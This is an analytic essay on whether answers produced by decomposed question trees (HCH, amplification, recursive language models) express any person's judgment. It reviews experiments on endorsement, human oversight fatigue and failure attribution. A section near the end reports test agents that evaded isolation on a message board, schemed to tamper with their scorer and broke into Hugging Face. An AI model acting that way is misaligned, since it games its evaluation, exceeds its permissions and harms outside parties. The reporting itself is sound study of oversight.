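### Ten minutes of programming and one line of a film review

Long before these results, researchers had tried splitting up real tasks. In Ought's relay programming experiment, programmers each worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed it on with their code and notes. Nobody planned the split in advance, and whoever had the problem decided what to do next. For instance, one problem about prime numbers clearly needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which somebody could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

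Anyone who knows the correct output for such a problem can judge the whole program without following the code. The experiment tested whether people can make progress through written notes, and it provides little evidence about endorsement. The last programmer in a relay could submit the correct number without being able to explain half of the program, which would be fine for a puzzle.

Ought (2020) came closer to the question with an experiment on Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then supported it with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Other participants each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was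 to hold, with at least four people judging every step. Ought analysed 49 of the resulting argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

A tree passed only if all its steps did. When participants saw a claim with no evidence, they did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, 11 trees passed, ten of them for true claims, and the trees for the other 14 true claims failed. These figures are flattering, because Ought chose the rule for combining the estimates after seeing the results. Under another reasonable rule, nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed.

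The rule that worked best passed a step if nearly the lowest of the judges' estimates of the chance that it held was above 23%. A judge who thought a step was only 30% likely to hold would therefore have counted towards passing it. The rule separated true claims from false ones fairly well, which is what Ought wanted it to do, but a person who gives a step a 30% chance hasn't endorsed it.

Even confident judges hadn't endorsed the claims. People who judged the top step had to estimate how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true, so someone could reasonably answer 95% while believing that one of the subclaims was nonsense. Someone checking a step in a tree usually does the same, approving the move from the replies to the conclusion and taking the replies on trust.

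Several false claims passed because judges didn't notice what was missing. According to one claim, the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached audiences around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the review emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception, and expressed excitement that it was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. None of the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics, and the second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations.

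In another tree, quotations about "rich kids" and "brats" supported a claim that a film was about high-school activists. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the characters were immature adults, but the clues were scattered through the text, and no short quotation contained enough of them. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases, and they might. But the experts who wrote these trees already knew the answers, which nobody in a real tree would know.

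### Books that few people had time to read

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried a similar approach on whole books. They divided each book into sections and had a version of GPT-3 summarise every section, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. The researchers decided in advance how to split the task. During training, people wrote and compared summaries of short passages, so they could help improve the model without reading the book.

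For 40 popular books from 2020, the researchers asked people who had read each book to score its final summaries out of seven. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% scored at least five. Many of the others read like lists of events.

This was impressive for 2021, and current models would do far better. It is also a simple example of the lawyer's mistake. A person can correctly approve a summary of every chapter and still have no opinion on whether the book is a comedy. However, the low scores can't all count as evidence that good steps made a bad whole, because the model also made many mistakes in individual sections and the ratings don't separate the two causes.

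All of this assumes that the answer comes from the steps people check. But a language model can write plausible reasoning and then give the answer it would have given without it. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a method in which the model splits a question into subquestions, answers each in a separate context, and combines the answers. To test whether the final answer depended on the reasoning, they cut it short or inserted a mistake and checked whether the answer changed.

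The final answer changed more often when the model had answered the subquestions separately. This method kept some, but not all, of the accuracy gain from step-by-step reasoning. The model chose how to split the questions, which came from standard tests with known solutions, so the researchers could judge the final answers. Someone who checks the steps of such a tree is at least checking what the answer depends on. If the answer didn't depend on the steps, they would only be approving an explanation written after the decision was made. But a person can check every step an answer depends on and still reject the answer.

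### A million correct moves

These experiments used models that are now long outdated, and by 2025 splitting a task could produce very high reliability. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues described MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

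Each call to the model produced a single move. The system asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out replies that were too long or had the wrong format, because these were signs that the model had become confused. To have a 99% chance of finishing such a puzzle without a mistake, a system needs an error rate of no more than about one in 100 million per move. If the model is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, requiring a three-vote lead gives about a 34% chance of a perfect run, while requiring a four-vote lead gives about 99%.

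The voters in MAKER were all copies of one model, so the paper is good evidence that copies can correct one another when most of their mistakes are slips. It doesn't show that they can correct a mistake they all share, because the researchers put the correct strategy in the instructions, which made shared mistakes unlikely.

They had also chosen the split, and anybody can check the whole solution with a short program. Asking who endorses a million correct moves would be as odd as asking who endorses the product of 351 and 5,019. This is probably the clearest case where an accurate answer leaves nothing for anyone to decide, and it suggests that the city can't learn from more votes per step whether its residents should accept design B.

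### Gardening advice

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) split questions between people and a model on much less tidy tasks. They used 1,886 items covering specialist knowledge, factual questions, long texts and the detection of deception. More than 420 members of the public took part, along with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers tried splitting only the questions on which the model's confidence was lowest. The model divided each of these into subtasks, about nine on average, and answered them all. People also answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

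The method did better than people answering the same questions without help by 10 percentage points on factual questions that required a search, 18 points on a set of very hard academic questions and 25 points on questions about long texts. On the long texts, only 0.5% of the subtasks went to people, so most of the improvement probably came from the model. On a test of graduate-level science, the method did 42 points worse than people without help. These figures come from only 122 questions in all, so the exact differences are not very reliable. When the researchers used the method alongside the model's own answers on the full set of tasks, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.2%.

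Splitting the questions made no difference on any of the three deception tests, in which people had to decide whether somebody was lying or whether an AI system was secretly working towards another goal. The model based its subtasks on the topic of the conversation. If an assistant had been giving gardening advice, the subtasks were about gardening, and none were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

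The people who answered those subtasks may have got every one right. They could have stood behind each answer, and the final verdict would still not have depended on what they thought of the assistant, because nobody had asked them. They were sometimes good at judging the assistant when they saw a whole conversation. On one of the three tests, they did slightly better than the model without any help, with 83% right against its 82%. Xu and colleagues found that they noticed attempts at manipulation that the model missed.

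A planted flaw or a bad estimate can show up as a mistake in some step, but here no step was wrong. Only someone who knew what the question was for could have objected, and the model had already determined what was asked.

### An experiment on endorsement

These studies measured whether the answers were good. To find out whether approving the steps amounts to approving the answer, researchers would have to ask the same people about both.

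Researchers could recruit 60 people and have each one answer every subquestion in their own set of small trees, which is about as close to HCH as an experiment with real people can get. Some of the questions would have known answers, and others would depend on values, such as which of two bus routes a town should close. Each participant would answer the subquestions over several weeks, with those from different trees mixed in a random order so that they couldn't easily tell which ones belonged together. A program would combine the answers. Two teams would break every question into subquestions in different ways, and half of the participants would get each team's version.

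Later, every participant would spend a full day on each whole question and write down an answer before learning their tree's answer. They would then read the complete record, including their own approvals, and say whether they endorsed the result. Some people will approve anything that seems to be their own work, so the researchers would test for this by showing a few participants a record with one altered step and the opposite conclusion. They would also plant obfuscated arguments in some of the trees with known answers.

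Suppose that participants who had approved every step endorsed the conclusion 95% of the time, that the conclusion usually matched what they had written after a day's thought, and that it made little difference which team had split the question. The lawyer would then have a good case, as would anyone who thinks an HCH tree's answer is Hugh's own. If the verdict on the bus routes depended mainly on the team, the answer would belong more to the designers, even if every participant had approved every step. The most awkward result would be that people endorsed whichever verdict they saw, including the altered ones, because their endorsement would then be very weak evidence of what they had decided.

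Accuracy and endorsement could also differ in the results. A tree might be right about the factual questions 90% of the time and still return verdicts on bus routes that half of the participants disowned. The city could reasonably use such a tree to forecast passenger numbers, but it would have to ask people about the route itself.

The experiment only works for questions that a person can think through in a day. With a tree of a billion participants, nobody could carry out the second half. Researchers could still run the experiment with trees of 10, 30 and 100 steps and see whether participants endorsed the conclusions less often as the trees grew. If the rate fell from 95% to 80% to 50%, it would be hard to believe that it would recover in a tree of a billion participants.

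## Whose answer it is once trained models do the work

In that experiment, people would answer the subquestions themselves. After distillation, a trained model answers in place of the tree, so a city that asks about two transit designs gets "design B" in a single step. The model may never choose a discount rate, even if every tree it learned from included that choice. An official who wanted to know why design B won could read the records of those trees, but the records would be about other questions.

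### Asking the person one time in a hundred

From early on, Christiano planned to use people sparingly. His first design for computing considered judgment starts with a machine that is extremely good at predicting the next entry in a log of questions, each followed by a person's answer. In 99% of cases, the machine answers a new question just by adding it to the log and predicting what comes next. In the other 1%, the person spends a few days on a training question, consulting the machine as often as they like, and adds their answer to the log. If the machine predicts perfectly, its answers are the person's considered judgment.

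Christiano's first version drew the training questions at random, and almost all random files are gibberish. A machine could correctly predict the person's response to 99.999% of them and still be wrong about every question that made sense. The person might also respond oddly to a question that did make sense, because someone who flipped 100,000 coins and found that they spelled out a question about scientific method would reasonably suspect a trick. Christiano's solution was to have the machine generate the training questions by predicting what the person would ask while working on other questions.

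So the person doesn't choose which questions to answer, and the machine helps to write them. In the later amplification scheme, the designer makes this choice. Christiano and colleagues say the system's designer would be responsible for ensuring that the training questions cover every subquestion that comes up along the way, as they must.

A 1% sample also gives the person much less control over single answers than over the system as a whole. Suppose a city asks the machine 100,000 questions and the machine mispredicts Hugh's answers to 100 of them. If Hugh answered a random 1% of the questions himself, he would find about one of those mistakes. He would learn that the machine is rarely wrong and could reasonably decide to keep using it, but the other 99 mistakes would go uncorrected.

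### Five puzzles and no person

Christiano and colleagues put a second model, H′, between the person and the main model, X, which gives the final answer. H′ learns only the person's part of the work, which is choosing subquestions and drawing conclusions from the replies. H′ then works with X to produce the examples that X learns from, so the person only has to give enough demonstrations to train H′. X therefore learns from a prediction of what a person would do when consulting an earlier version of X.

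They argue that this can still pass on the person's values. Nobody writes down what makes an answer good, but the person shows it when combining the replies. They add, however, that once X is very sophisticated, the person might let X choose the subquestions too.

Their 2018 experiments couldn't test whether values survive, because a program split the questions and every question had one right answer. In one puzzle, a rule rearranges the numbers from 1 to 64, and X has to find where a given number ends up after up to 64 applications of the rule. A natural way to split a question about 40 applications is to ask where the number ends up after 20, and then where the result ends up after 20 more. In the other puzzles, X has to find the value of a variable after a series of assignments, the sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern, the shortest path through a network, or the root of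 the tree that contains a given point.

X learned all five, using about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training. Following the program's splits all the way down would have been inefficient for every puzzle, and OpenAI describes the method as a way to learn a direct solution from the pieces alone. The experiments therefore suggest that a model can learn a tree's answers without keeping its structure. This makes it harder to say that the designers decide the answer, because the researchers wrote every split and the finished model didn't need any of them. OpenAI planned to involve people later, but it described the intended result as a "totally automated system".

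### Is a prediction of what Hugh would say his decision?

Suppose Hugh is hiking without a phone when his cousin invites him to a wedding on the day of his choir's concert. His sister knows he would choose the concert, so she declines for him. Hugh hasn't decided to miss the wedding, because he doesn't know about it. But if he had told her before he left to decline anything that clashed with the concert, it would be natural to say he had decided, even though he never saw the invitation.

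A model trained on Hugh's answers can resemble either case. If he has always used 2% when answering many questions about discounting, and knows that the model will apply his answers elsewhere, then its use of 2% for the transit designs is a lot like his sister following his instructions. But the model might instead have inferred the rate from his age and the newspapers he reads. That prediction could be just as accurate, but accuracy alone wouldn't make it his answer, because no judgment of his would have led to it.

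Hugh can also change his mind. If he reads a book about climate change and comes to favour 1%, his own answers will change, but the model's will stay the same until somebody retrains it. Hugh has then lost some control over the answers to whoever decides when to retrain the model.

If his sister is wrong and Hugh would have gone to the wedding, her reply expresses only her own opinion of him. A model's wrong prediction may not even express an opinion. Suppose Hugh would have said 2%, but H′ predicts 6%, so design A comes out cheaper. Hugh would reject that rate, and nobody else chose it. The view that the answer is nobody's decision fits this case better than it fits a tree of people, where somebody picked the rate.

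The mistake can then affect the answers Hugh himself gives. X learns from the wrong prediction that design A is cheaper. Later, Hugh asks X which design is cheaper, relies on the reply, and recommends A. H′ would also have predicted A, so its prediction would match Hugh's answer. Comparing the two would reveal the mistake only if Hugh also worked out the cost without X's help.

### When the root is a model

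Many current systems have no Hugh to predict. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built trees in which every node is a language model, to handle texts far too long for one model to read. The computer holds the text in memory, and the root model receives only the text's length, a short opening passage, and instructions for accessing the rest. The root then writes code that cuts the text into pieces and calls other models on them, in a loop if necessary. After each run of the code, the root receives only a short part of the printed output. Once the code stores something in a variable called "Final", the system returns it as the answer.

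They tested this with GPT-5 at the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini below it. On questions that required finding evidence among 1,000 documents, the recursive system got 91% right, while GPT-5 alone scored zero because the documents didn't fit in its context window. On a task that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, and the recursive system scored 58 with one level of helpers and 76 with three. Recursion wasn't always the best method, since a coding agent that kept the 1,000 documents in a file got 94% of those questions right.

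The root in this system can return a long answer it has never read, much as the Australian tax official sent out a letter unread. But the official used somebody else's template, whereas the root writes the code that splits the question and combines the replies. The root is therefore also a designer, because it in effect writes a new overseer's manual for each question.

A model can even learn from another model how to split questions. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained a small model to do this on 1,000 recorded runs of a much larger one, without any human demonstrations of splitting. The small model's scores improved by a median of 28% on tasks unrelated to those in the recordings.

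In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) describes the general change as a shift from carrying out a policy to generating one. A conventional program that manages servers checks for known faults and applies repairs that a developer chose in advance. An agent built on a language model works out a course of action after it receives its goal. If such an agent compares the transit designs on cost first and never considers flooding, its developers may not have chosen or even foreseen this. They still set its permissions and computing budget, so they keep a good deal of control over what it can do.

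The root may also have little record of how its helpers reached their answers. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the system deletes a helper's working as soon as the helper finishes and passes only the answer upwards. To find out why a helper chose 2%, a node would have to ask again, and the new reply might give a different reason. Investigators could still find the original reasoning if the operators kept a separate log.

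### Where a person still enters

Somebody has to ask the question, and in some systems people also answer parts of it. Xu and colleagues sent people the subtasks on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The participants saw how the model had split the whole question and its proposal for each part, and they could override its high-confidence answers. They therefore had a limited veto and saw more than most helpers in a tree would.

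But people may not use a veto against a persuasive model. In another part of the study, participants saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. On the questions where the model was least confident, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The gain was about 17 percentage points where the model's suggestions were correct, but only about five points where it was wrong, which could have been chance. People mostly accepted good suggestions and seldom corrected bad ones, so the final answers contained less of their own judgment than the higher accuracy might suggest.

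When AI agents write software, a person often approves each action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this work wears people out. After many requests for permission, users stop reading what they approve. Experienced programmers start treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. People also lose skills they no longer practise, so they are least prepared to step in when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983.

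Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this could affect training. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, a tired person's quick "yes" rewards whatever made approval easy, such as a confident summary that leaves out the awkward details. The next model may then produce more such summaries. This would undermine the claim that a model inherits its overseer's judgment, because the overseer's approvals would increasingly reflect what they had learned to accept from earlier models.

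Some of the evidence in their position paper comes from early studies and self-reports. They consider the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent takes actions and asks people to authorise them. That seems right, but it also suggests that the danger depends on the kind of work people do. A person in Christiano's 1% scheme would spend days on a question, which is much better practice than clicking "approve" every two minutes.

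Some of their remedies would help show whether a person was really deciding. For example, users could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, so that a later reader could tell whether they had changed it. Employers could also plant known errors among the agent's proposals and count how many the users caught. The same test would show whether a human root had a working veto.

### Finding the step that went wrong

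When a system of many agents fails, its developers want to know which agent to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems. They defined the "decisive error" in each as the earliest error whose correction, with later steps adjusted to match, would have turned the failure into a success.

Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the failures. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and sometimes disagreed until they had discussed a case. The researchers then gave language models the same task. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for finding the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time. In one hand-built system, whose records ran to as many as 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell almost to zero on the longest records. The methods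 were better at recognising patterns across all of that system's failures, and each correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors.

Those tests mainly used GPT-4o, a long-outdated OpenAI model, but the gap has lasted. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was still much worse at finding the step than at naming the agent. Specialised training does help. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes an eight-billion-parameter model that did better at this than much larger general-purpose models.

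Newer test sets don't rely on experts' opinions about what went wrong. *ReCast* (2026) uses a set of 12,326 failed runs. The set's makers inserted an error into each successful run they used and kept the result only if the run then failed. The cause is therefore known, but *DeFA* (2026), which uses the same set, notes that some of the runs have more than one acceptable answer.

A decisive error also need not be blameworthy. In the case of the water main, Tess gave the first false reply, and correcting it would have prevented the patients from missing treatment, so by this definition the decisive error was hers. But she had good reason to believe what she said. Developers need to know where a correction would have worked, and the definition identifies that point, but it doesn't determine who should apologise to the patients.

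The definition often can't be applied to a question of value. An investigator can't replace a discount rate of 2% with the correct one if no rate is correct. At most, they could try other rates and see which ones changed the answer. That would show how much the answer depended on the choice of rate, but not that anyone had made an error.

Sometimes the fault doesn't lie with any single agent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 runs in which poor coordination and faults in the system's design did as much harm as individual models' errors. If a failure is caused by a rule like the one that kept Vik from mentioning the inspection date, replacing the agent in Vik's position won't prevent the next failure.

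### Passing the blame up the chain

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, start from the idea that delegating a task means handing over authority and responsibility as well as splitting up the work, so somebody has to keep track of both. For example, a city's software agent might hire a forecasting agent, which in turn hires an agent to count passengers. If the count is wrong, the city holds the forecaster liable even though the counting agent made the mistake, and the forecaster seeks compensation from the counting agent.

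In a long chain, the person at the start may have no realistic way to check the agents at the end. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest requiring an agent, at set points, either to accept full liability for everything further down or to stop and ask a person for fresh authority. They also warn against adding a human who has no real control and is there only to take the blame. A tired employee who approves 400 actions a day could easily end up in that position.

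These rules are about who is answerable, and they work best when separate companies run the agents. One company may run every node in a recursive language model, so a claim by one node against another would mean little. The residents would have to complain to the company or to the city that used its system.

Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to delegate only work whose results somebody can verify, and to keep splitting any task that is too subjective to check. Splitting works for a passenger count, but a city could split the choice of discount rate into a hundred parts without finding one that proves 2% correct. They accept that highly subjective tasks usually need a person to specify the values, so by their account an agent that reached this choice should stop and ask the city.

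### Who broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that 700 of them joined the attack. METR and Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, searched the agents' recorded reasoning for their motives. The most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared infrastructure and credentials.

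These agents used a message board, which worked like the shared memory in strong HCH, to pursue a goal that their developers hadn't set. They weren't nodes of a tree, though, and nobody had given them a common question. They divided up the work, and one of them organised a large part of the research into cheating, whereas the agents in Vaid's study had only copied cheats from one another. The agents joined the attack for different reasons, but Scott Shapiro's account of acting together requires only a shared plan. This is probably the best case so far for attributing an action to a group of AI agents, though about 500 of those on the board didn't join the attack.

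OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had worked to understand and address "misaligned model activity" and had strengthened its safeguards.

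These accounts can all be true of the same event. METR and Redwood described what the agents did and why, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards from the investigation. OpenAI attributes the activity to the models and, in its reply to the suit, treats the problem as one the whole industry faces. Bonta also says in the lawsuit that the models cheated and deceived, but he seeks to hold the company responsible. He doesn't need to show which of the 700 agents did what, because his case rests on OpenAI's choices before and during the tests. The court has not yet ruled on his claims.

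### How the four views fare without people

The view that the answer is the root person's own is weakened the most when no node is a person. Its best argument was that Hugh made every judgment in the tree, but he makes none in a recursive language model. A defender could instead attribute the answer to the person who asked the question. If a mayor tells the system to discount the future at 2% and decides for herself how many passengers are worth a demolished home, those judgments are still hers. But if she only asks which design is better and accepts the reply, she has decided little beyond following the advice. The defender could also say that the root model has taken Hugh's place, since the nodes may all be copies of it. The answer would then express the model's judgment, if models have judgments, rather than any person's.

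The collective view is more plausible for some systems than for others. Agents that share a memory and keep working for days can form plans together, as the ones on the message board did. The copies of a model that each supplied one move for MAKER had no more chance to form a shared plan or view than people who each answer one question in a survey.

For the designer view, answerability and authorship are separate questions. A company can open its records, retrain a model and pay damages, but the models in an all-model tree can't do any of these things. The SCHUFA ruling similarly put the duty to explain a credit score on the company that had calculated it. But designers are less plausible as authors when the root model decides how to split each question. Their claim to authorship is strongest when they have fixed both the split and the values, for instance by putting a discount rate in the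 instructions that every node receives.

Using trained models strengthens the view that the answer is nobody's decision, as far as authorship is concerned. In a tree of people, somebody had to pick the discount rate, but a trained model may reach its verdict without picking one, or may use one that came from a wrong prediction. Residents who lost their bus route could still sue the city or the company that built the system. But if they asked why costs thirty years away counted for so little, the company's engineers might truthfully reply that nobody had chosen the number.
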